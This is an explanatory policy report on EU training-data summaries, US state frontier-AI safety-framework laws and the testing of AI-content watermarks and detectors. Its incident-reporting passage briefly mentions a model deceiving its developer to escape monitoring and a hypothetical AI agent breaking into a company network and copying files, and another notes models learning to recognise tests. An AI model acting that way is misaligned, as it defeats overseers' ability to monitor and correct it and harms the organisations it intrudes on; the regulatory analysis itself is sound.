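The field on web domains matters most to rightsholders, since many of them publish on their own sites. The European Commission asks for names such as "example.com" and suggests that labs provide the list as a downloadable file. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that companies were unsure about the scope of this rule. The most natural reading is that a lab ranks its domains by the amount of content scraped and lists the top tenth. A large lab that scraped 10 million domains would then list a million. A small firm would reach its limit of 1,000 once it had scraped 20,000 domains. But the rule could also be read to cover only the largest sites that together supply 10% of the content, perhaps a few dozen names.

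The ranking favours big sites on either reading. A poet with 50 poems on a small website probably won't find the site on the list, even if the lab scraped every poem. For such cases the Commission recommends that labs tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but labs don't have to do this.

The rule also applies only to crawling by the lab or on its behalf. If the lab gets the same pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web, it names the archive and doesn't have to list the domains. The archive publishes new versions regularly, so readers can't tell from its name alone which pages a lab used.

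OpenAI's answer gives categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". OpenAI's best defence is that the explanatory notice describes the domain list as being in "summarised narrative form". But the instruction for the field is to list names, and a footnote to the notice confirms this, so categories seem unlikely to satisfy it.

### How the size field lost its detail

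The field for the amount of training data shows how the two sides divided the template. In June 2024, more than a year before the final version, the think tank Open Future published its proposal for the template, *Sufficiently detailed?* (2024). Open Future wanted labs to give precise figures for the size and composition of their datasets.

The AI Office then held a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. It presented a preliminary version to participants in the GPAI Code process, and 111 stakeholders commented. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* described the draft as setting up a major dispute between developers and rightsholders.

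On the final form, the lab reports the size of its text training data by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and a model trained on 11 trillion tokens falls into the same band as one trained on 100 trillion. The European Commission also decided not to ask for the exact mix of sources.

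*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the think tank Open Future, complains that the AI Office replaced precise figures with broad ranges. It also says the final template follows the think tank's categories of data sources and its demand to cover all stages of training. The form's structure therefore kept campaigners' ideas, but its level of detail ended up much closer to what the labs wanted.

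We can't tell whose comments led to the bands. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) note that the final drafting took place in private. They found it hard to work out why the form included some fields and omitted others.

### Rightsholders' claims and labs' secrets

Rightsholders want details because they can't enforce their rights, or negotiate a licence, without knowing who used their work. If a developer says only that a model learned from "news sites", a newspaper can't tell whether it has a claim. In March 2025, major copyright holders also objected to the draft GPAI Code, saying it "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" when AI companies' crawlers encounter their work (Fortune, 2025).

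Labs regard the choice of training data as a competitive advantage. The Reuters article *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called this data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The Act's preamble partly supports the labs, since it requires the summary to take account of trade secrets and to be "generally comprehensive" in scope "instead of technically detailed".

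The European Commission responded by asking for the most detail about public datasets, because anyone can already download them, and the least about licensed data, because the rightsholders already know about the contracts they signed.

That reasoning works well for licensed data, at least for copyright. It supports more disclosure for scraped data, whose owners usually weren't asked. A list of domains would show competitors which sites a lab found useful, but not how the lab cleaned the data or how heavily it weighted each source.

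Naming a site also makes it easier for the site's owner to sue. That risk is real and probably explains some of the lab's reluctance, but the risk of being sued isn't a trade secret. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help people enforce their rights, so the risk of a claim is a weak reason to leave the names out.

### The first summaries, and how researchers graded them

The large labs started late. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries in December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models, all models released after the duty began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Providers are supposed to publish the summary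 by the time a model goes on the market, but the labs seem to have worked towards the enforcement date.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft hadn't labelled as a summary under the Act. They divided the template into 242 checks and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1, giving important fields more weight. One researcher scored each document and another verified the result. "Transparency" measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, while "usefulness" measured whether people could find it, understand it and act on it.

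The table shows the transparency scores for the main sections, with both overall scores at the bottom.

| Section | SmolLM3 | Apertus | Bielik v3 | Bria 3.2 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 74% | 75% | 87% | 70% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 96% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 4% |
| Scraped data | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
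| Data processing | 92% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 52% |
| Overall transparency | 83% | 93% | 88% | 87% | 33% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 97% | 71% | 95% | 25% |

Apertus, a Swiss public project, filled in every field and marked the ones that didn't apply. Hugging Face, which made SmolLM3, omitted a field about synthetic data and put the answer in the next one. The Polish project behind Bielik lost points because it referred readers to other documents for details of its public datasets. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a complete summary for Phi-4 because the model came out before August 2025.

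The high scores warrant some caution because Blankvoort and colleagues ignored checks that didn't apply, so a developer that truthfully answered "no" to a question could get full marks for the section. Bria says it used only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. A lab that crawls millions of sites has to do much more work for the same score. The researchers also counted optional fields as mandatory, so a provider could meet the legal minimum without scoring 100%.

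The published totals don't quite match the method in the paper, which describes the overall score as an average of the section scores. A plain average of all eight sections would give Apertus about 95% for transparency instead of 93%. The five documents would still rank in the same order, and the gap between Phi-4 and the others is far too large for this discrepancy to explain.

Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. On 7 August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's decision to give categories was therefore normal in the industry. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but the researchers found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

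They found other gaps. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date but didn't say when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it did. Google covered a family of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often showed important differences between related models. Mistral didn't identify its crawlers. It may do so elsewhere, since Uuk reports that signatories of the GPAI Code promise to publish information about the crawlers they use.

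By late 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 training-data summaries and had graded 64 of them. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C, Mistral Large 3 received C for both, and most of Anthropic's summaries received C and D+. The French developer Pleias received A+ for both, so a provider can complete the form well, though Pleias may not use the same kind of data as a large lab.

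The researchers also listed 46 models, including 14 from Google, that they thought needed a summary but didn't have one. Some of these may be legally covered by another document, because the Commission lets related models share a summary if its contents would be identical.

### What the AI Office has done since August

According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office can demand technical documentation and training summaries under Article 91 and commission independent evaluations of models under Article 92. The Office can also request corrections, and the maximum fine is the same as for marking violations.

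The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies included developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions. Companies must reply to a formal request and can be fined just for ignoring repeated requests.

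The requests may have had some effect. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Its later list also includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The start of enforcement and the release of new models could also explain these additions, and Virkkunen didn't name the companies the Commission had contacted.

The quality of the training-data summaries has had less public attention than safety. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) shows that the focus by October was on lab incidents. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone over a training summary. Until it objects to an answer like OpenAI's list of categories, other labs have little reason to name their domains.

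The European Commission says the AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not investigate whether the provider used a particular work. The office could still compare the public summary with the technical documentation, which must describe the data's origin in more detail. Rightsholders can't make that comparison because the documentation is confidential.

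### What a completed form can and can't tell people

When companies fill in the same form, readers can see what each one leaves out. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies, gave OpenAI zero for disclosing its main public datasets. Nine months later, the template led OpenAI to name one, Common Crawl. This is a small gain, but anyone can now see that the adjoining fields name no other datasets. Maynard, a blogger who has collected the summaries in a dataset, argues that each one reveals little by design and that their value comes from comparing them.

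The form's narrative answers make such comparisons harder. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions, clearer guidance on what each field should contain, and a central website where providers would submit their summaries. A web form could, for instance, reject answers to the domain question that contain no domain names.

Even a perfect list would leave out how the lab made its choices. Two labs could name the same archive but keep very different parts of it. The template covers opt-outs and illegal content but explicitly excludes the methods a lab uses to select data that will make its model more capable. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure won't create accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems stay hidden.

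California's law has a similar limit. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the state requires high-level summaries but doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. An illustrator might learn which dataset to check, but not whether a particular drawing was in it. xAI nonetheless asked an appeals court on 18 November to stop California from enforcing the law against it.

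A recent European case shows why the missing details matter. Like Company, a press publisher, brought a claim in Hungary over Google's use of its articles in the Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini's models on those articles. It therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible. A list of scraped domains could have provided some evidence either way, if the publisher's site was large enough to appear on it.

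Szpunar did consider the questions about Gemini's answers admissible, because the chatbot had presumably retrieved the publisher's articles to respond to users. The Commission's template doesn't require labs to disclose material that a model only retrieves this way, unless the model also learns from it.

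## Publishing a safety framework when the law leaves the thresholds to the developer

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it manages the severe harm its models might cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027 and Illinois from 2028. In Europe, the safety chapter of the GPAI Code requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to write a framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. None of these texts sets an acceptable level of risk.

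The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets some thresholds itself. The framework duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as in the 70-billion-parameter example in the previous section. The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition doesn't specify how likely such an incident must be. Two labs could agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one and disagree about whether that risk is "material".

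The table shows the main phrases in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| Text | Operative words | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, thresholds | "Defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" | Where each threshold lies and how to test for it |
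| SB 53, safeguards | "Applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" | Which safeguards to use and how strong they must be |
| RAISE Act | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same subjects | The same values, explained more fully |
| GPAI Code, thresholds | "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" that are "measurable" | The capability, the measure and the number |
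| GPAI Code, safety margin | "appropriate for the systemic risk" | The size of the margin |
| GPAI Code, release | "only proceed" if the risks "are determined to be acceptable" | What counts as acceptable, with reasons |

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, which a company could do in general terms. New York requires the description to be "in detail", which leaves less room for generalities. The Code goes furthest, because the word "appropriate" gives the AI Office a basis for objecting to the threshold itself.

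### How a lab fills in the values

A lab starts with the risks its framework will cover. The Code requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. The American definition omits manipulation, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that a human hacker directs with a model's help could therefore fall outside it.

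The lab then sets thresholds. Under the Code, these must be based on what the model can do, and at least one must be beyond its present abilities so that the lab plans for more capable models. The lab must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, signatories discussed these forecasts with the AI Office at their third taskforce meeting.

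Even when a threshold is exact, a test can miss a model that has reached it. For example, a lab might decide to add safeguards once a model succeeds in at least 10 of 20 simulated network attacks. A model whose true success rate is 50% would score 9 or fewer 41% of the time, and the lab would wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. If the lab acted at 7 successes instead, it would miss such a model only 6% of the time. The lab chooses both the threshold and the safety margin that the Code requires to account for such errors. The margin must also allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that people learn to bypass.

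For each threshold, the framework must outline the safeguards the lab will need once a model reaches it. These might include filtering harmful requests, limiting access to vetted users, or strengthening protection against model theft. The Code lists security measures but lets a lab replace them with others that achieve the same objectives.

The rules for changing a framework matter because a lab could otherwise raise a threshold just as a model was about to cross it. The European Commission's text requires labs to review the framework at least every 12 months, record changes and the reasons for them in a changelog, and send the AI Office a copy within five business days of confirming an update. California requires an annual review and gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change. Under California's rules, a lab could apparently change its framework, release a model the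 next day and publish the change four weeks later, although it must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the release.

Labs can start from an example framework that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote and placed in the public domain. METR based it mainly on the Code and secondly on the common elements of labs' existing policies. In a later version, METR (2025) marks which parts come from the Code. The European Commission has also published an interpretation of one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns the Code's four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) into a detailed checklist. The checklist clarifies who must decide, but not where they should set the thresholds.

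### Three labs and one cyber threshold

Developers' frameworks set considerably different thresholds when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for cyber capability. A model reached "High" if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reached "Critical" if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

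Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one cyber level, for models that gave attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and mentioned restricted access as a possible response.

A lab can test for OpenAI's levels largely by having a model attack simulated networks. Google's level also requires an estimate of how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's on identical tests. OpenAI's "Critical" level is closer to California's definition, which concerns attacks without human oversight, while Google's level also covers help to human attackers.

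All three approaches were compatible with SB 53, which requires a developer to explain its thresholds but doesn't specify a threshold for each kind of attack. The Code is stricter. It names cyber offences among its four risks, so a signatory must define a measurable tier for them and can't simply promise to investigate. All three companies signed the Code. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the Code.

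### From voluntary policies to law

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature called voluntary frameworks an established "industry best practice" but added that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. New York adopted almost the same finding.

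California's legislature had previously passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls the new bill much narrower and "very light-touch", and says it relies on transparency to ensure safety.

The bill New York's legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that an amendment then replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

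The amendment to New York's RAISE Act clarified which documents a company must produce, but removed the general limit on risk without replacing it with a more specific one. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

It is less clear whether the Code also copied the labs. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety measures with what companies already did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". The idea of thresholds tied to safeguards came from the labs, but many of the duties around it are new.

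The state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and add duties that a voluntary policy could leave out. The table's Illinois column is based on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
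|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes, from 2027 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
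| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The incident deadlines apply to a narrow set of events. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, so the high thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion apply again. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, copied some files and hurt nobody, its developer might have nothing to report.

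Whistleblower protection is also narrow. SB 53 protects only "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who noticed that the company had skipped a test would have to rely on other laws. Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel.

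Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the main way the Illinois law goes beyond the other two states' laws. Under the bill, the auditor sees unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer and can't receive a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's framework and reporting duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. A lab with a very high threshold could therefore pass if it had published the threshold and kept to it.

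### When a rival releases an unsafe model

Some frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a lab relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. In its April 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements in that situation. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

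The argument for such a clause is that if criminals can use another company's model instead, strict safeguards would lose the lab customers and make the public hardly any safer. This argument is strongest when both models offer the same dangerous help to the same people, and weaker if the rival's model is less capable, harder to obtain or likely to be withdrawn soon.

Small increases in risk can also compound across releases from different labs. If each new release raised the existing risk by 10%, its developer could call the increase small, but after 20 such releases the risk would be 6.7 times as high.

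The AI Office raised these clauses with signatories of the GPAI Code on 17 July 2026. According to Uuk's summary, the Office told them a provider could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives a similar account. Neither account describes what would count as exceptional or how much evidence a lab would need.

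The AI Office's statement narrows the labs' freedom even though their frameworks stay the same. A clause like OpenAI's already promised evidence and a procedure, but OpenAI would have judged whether it had met its own conditions. Now a signatory has to expect the AI Office to judge that too, and to ask why the situation was exceptional. The statement isn't binding, but the AI Office also enforces the Act.

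The Code's wording gives the AI Office good grounds for an even stricter view. A signatory may proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a competitor's release doesn't make those risks smaller. A lab could answer that the Code lets it define acceptability, including by comparison with models already on the market. It would then have to justify how that comparison keeps the overall risk acceptable.

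The Code itself uses marginal reasoning in one place. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Stealing the weaker model would give a thief little that wasn't already free. Outsiders can at least partly check this comparison, whereas a marginal-risk clause may depend on the lab's own view of how unsafe a competitor is.

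The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 excludes dangerous information only if it is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model". If a rival's chatbot gives out weapon-making instructions, a developer can't use that fact to exclude the same output from its own assessment. But SB 53 doesn't prohibit marginal-risk clauses, and a lab that invoked one already in its framework could claim to be following the framework.

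### Alleged breaches

Under all three state laws, a large developer can face a penalty for not following its own framework. A lab's voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable, but what it requires depends on the lab's wording.

An early dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its safety framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, that its tests hadn't shown this ability, and that it had complied with SB 53.

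OpenAI had kept its promise under its own reading, but under the Midas Project's reading the release broke the law, even if it caused no harm. Only California's attorney general can bring such a case, so the Midas Project couldn't ask a court to decide which reading was right.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the European AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. They appear to have concerned copyright and training data, not safety thresholds. An inquiry into a safety framework could also begin with a formal request. The AI Office could examine more than California's attorney general, since it can ask whether a threshold was appropriate as well as whether the lab respected it.

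The possible penalties also differ greatly. In California, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The AI Act's limit is 3% of turnover.

### Whether developers should set the limits

The best argument for letting developers set their own thresholds is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones into law. A fixed score on a cybersecurity test would soon be useless if models mastered the test or learned to recognise it. California's legislators expected even their definition of a frontier model to become outdated, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. Labs can revise a framework faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and publishing the framework lets competitors and researchers criticise it.

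Developers also have a conflict of interest, since a lower threshold can delay a product. Making the framework binding may worsen this. A lab that promises outside testing before every release breaks the law if it skips one test, while a lab that promises testing "where appropriate" probably does not. Lawyers will tend to prefer the second wording, so penalties for broken promises can discourage labs from making precise ones.

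Different methods also make it hard for a regulator to compare labs. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over biological risk evaluations, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as when to stop testing. Labs would have to disclose these choices but would still be free to make them.

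Her proposal would help outsiders see where labs differ, but a lab could disclose a very permissive threshold and keep it. Regulators could go somewhat further by requiring every lab to run a few common tests and report the results in the same format. Labs would still be free to add better tests. New York may be able to do part of this, because its law lets the new AI office within the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting and publication requirements.

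The labs' expertise is a good reason to let them design tests and estimate how likely an attack is. It is a much weaker reason to let them set the likelihood above which they must withhold a model, because that threshold depends on how much danger other people should have to accept in return for the model's benefits. Engineers who can measure the danger accurately have no special authority to accept it on other people's behalf.

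## Testing whether the marks work: internal benchmarks and outside audits

Labs also set most of the thresholds when they test their own marks. The Transparency Code requires signatories to check whether their marking and detection are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, the four qualities in Article 50(2). They must test before releasing a generative system and regularly afterwards, under conditions that resemble real use. The code defines each quality but sets no threshold for passing.

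### From four adjectives to tests

Under the European Commission's text, marking and detection are effective if people can access the result and understand what it means. A lab can hardly judge this without showing people results, so user studies, which the code leaves optional, are probably the only convincing evidence.

For now, testing interoperability mostly means checking whether a lab has built one of the code's four solutions for looking up watermarks across providers. Labs must have built one by February 2027.

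Reliability covers how accurate the detector is on unaltered content and how that accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. The lab must test the detector on its own marked output and on other content. As far as possible, it should use material that was not used to develop the system.

The code's glossary defines the error rate as the probability that a detector wrongly classifies something as AI-generated. Read literally, this covers false alarms but not missed marks, so a detector that never reported anything would have an error rate of zero. But the code also requires tests on marked samples, which would make little sense if misses didn't count.

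To test robustness, the lab repeats the same measurements on altered content. The code lists three groups of ordinary alterations. The first changes the content in place, such as by compressing it or converting it to a new file format. The second shifts its parts around, such as by cropping a picture or paraphrasing a text. The third takes content out of digital form and back, such as by printing and scanning it. Labs must also test deliberate attacks, but they choose which ones are plausible for their product.

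| Part of the test | What the code fixes | What the lab chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Own marked output and other content, of varied length, size and meaning | The number of samples and the mix |
| Threshold | Nothing | The score at which the detector reports a mark |
| Accuracy | "Relevant metrics", such as the error rate | Which metrics to use and what counts as low |
| Ordinary alterations | Examples in three groups | How severe each one is, and whether to combine them |
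| Attacks | Four types: copying, removal, regeneration and modification | Which attacks are plausible |
| Testers | Outside experts are optional | Whether to invite any |
| Results | Authorities can request documentation and access to the tools | Whether to publish anything |

Signatories can use internal benchmarks and industry practice until recognised benchmarks exist, particularly ones the AI Office has endorsed. A company that builds on another firm's model can rely on that firm's test results.

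Under the code, a lab's marks are also judged together. If metadata survives in 40% of shared pictures and the detector finds the watermark in 80%, the combined detection rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on how often both marks fail on the same picture. A good combined score can hide a weak watermark, so a careful lab would report each mark's detection rate separately.

### A test plan with numbers

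To test an image detector, a lab might collect 1,000 marked pictures and 3,000 unmarked ones, including photographs, drawings and output from other companies' systems. The pictures should vary in size and subject, since a picture of an empty sky may hold a hidden pattern less well than one of a crowd. For text, the lab would vary the length and include difficult subjects such as mathematics.

The lab then sets the detector's threshold using a separate set of pictures, before seeing the test results, so that it can't pick whichever threshold makes the detector look best. Both error rates must also be measured at the same threshold, since changing it lowers one and raises the other.

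Suppose the detector raises no false alarm on the 3,000 unmarked pictures. The true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 3,000 independent samples is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The lab can therefore claim only that the rate is below about 0.1%. To claim a rate below 0.01%, it would need to test about 30,000 unmarked pictures without a false alarm. A single false alarm among the original 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%.

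This calculation assumes that the samples are independent and resemble the content the detector will check in practice. The lab would learn much less from 3,000 frames taken from ten videos than from 3,000 unrelated pictures.

The detection rate also needs a margin of error. If the detector finds 950 of the 1,000 marked pictures, the rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93.5% to 96%. Results for particular subjects are less certain because they rest on fewer pictures. If the set includes 100 portraits and the detector finds 80, the true rate for portraits could plausibly be between 71% and 87%.

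The lab then repeats the test on pictures it has cropped, compressed or otherwise altered, at several levels of severity and with the same threshold. It should alter the unmarked pictures too, in case compression causes false alarms. It should also combine alterations, because someone might take a screenshot, crop it and post it on a platform that compresses it. If 90% of marks survive each of these three steps, and the losses are independent, about 73% survive all three.

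A useful report would give the false positive and false negative rates for each type of content and each alteration, with the number of samples and the uncertainty. The code calls for labs to report performance but not confidence intervals. A lab could comply by writing "no false positives" after testing 50 pictures, even though that result can't rule out a true rate of nearly 6%.

### What labs and the Commission's expert have reported

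OpenAI has published relatively detailed results for text, including the differences between subjects and languages described earlier. Rijo also reports that detection dropped to 17% after 25% of the words had changed. The code lists replacing words among the ordinary alterations, so this is a weak result on a test the code requires. It doesn't prove a breach, because signatories only have to achieve robustness as far as the technology allows.

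Anthropic's summary of its text watermark covers quality, cost and privacy but gives no detection rates. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes that there is "no track record" of what a regulator will accept as compliant marking. Anthropic plans to widen access to its detector over time, but an approved researcher could already measure the false positive rate by submitting several thousand texts that people wrote without AI.

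For images and video, the Commission ordered a study from an outside expert. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, Fritz (2026) compared signed metadata, unsigned metadata, watermarks and fingerprinting against the Act's requirements. Several techniques looked promising on robustness and scale, but none fully worked in every context.

Fritz finished the manuscript in October 2025, two months before the experts published the code's first draft. His conclusion supports their decision to require more than one mark, but a lab can't use it to determine how well the marks have to perform together.

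Fritz also points out that many image hosts strip large metadata records to save space, and that a signed C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture itself. He describes a smaller alternative, the Secure Evidence Attribution Label, which signs a file's existing metadata and publishes the keys through the domain name system. A smaller record would give hosts less reason to strip it, though platforms also remove metadata to protect privacy.

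### Audits of generators and detectors

The best evidence on marking before the duty applied comes from Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They chose 50 widely used image generators and made at least two images with each, one from a neutral prompt and one from a prompt for an obvious deep fake. They searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and any watermarks that had a public detector. They also read each company's documentation and any available code.

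They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Five of these marked only some of their pictures, so 14 marked them consistently. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used watermarks; Google's Gemini used both.

| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
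| Model or app on the hosting site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had built watermarking into some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't find the watermark in the output of many apps that used those models. This is evidence against leaving marking to the companies that make the apps, as the final code largely does.

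The study may have missed watermarks that companies hadn't documented. Some systems also had no download button, and saving a picture another way might have removed its metadata. The true share of systems with marks could therefore have been higher than 38%, though probably not among the small apps, which had little reason to hide a watermark.

Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an audit of detectors soon after 2 August 2026. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS ran 243 tests covering 13 companies with image, video or audio generators. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own generator.

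Indicator said the missing detectors seemed to conflict with current legal obligations. This argument is stronger under California's law, which applied at once, than under the AI Act, which gave older systems until 2 December to comply. The existing detectors' failures are more worrying because each company had both the generator and the detector and could have run the same test before launch.

A Reuters test of Meta's detector in July shows how much the severity of an alteration matters. According to GDN Online, which carried the story, the detector recognised all 40 original pictures from Meta's Muse Image model but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Because the sample was small, the true failure rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 69%.

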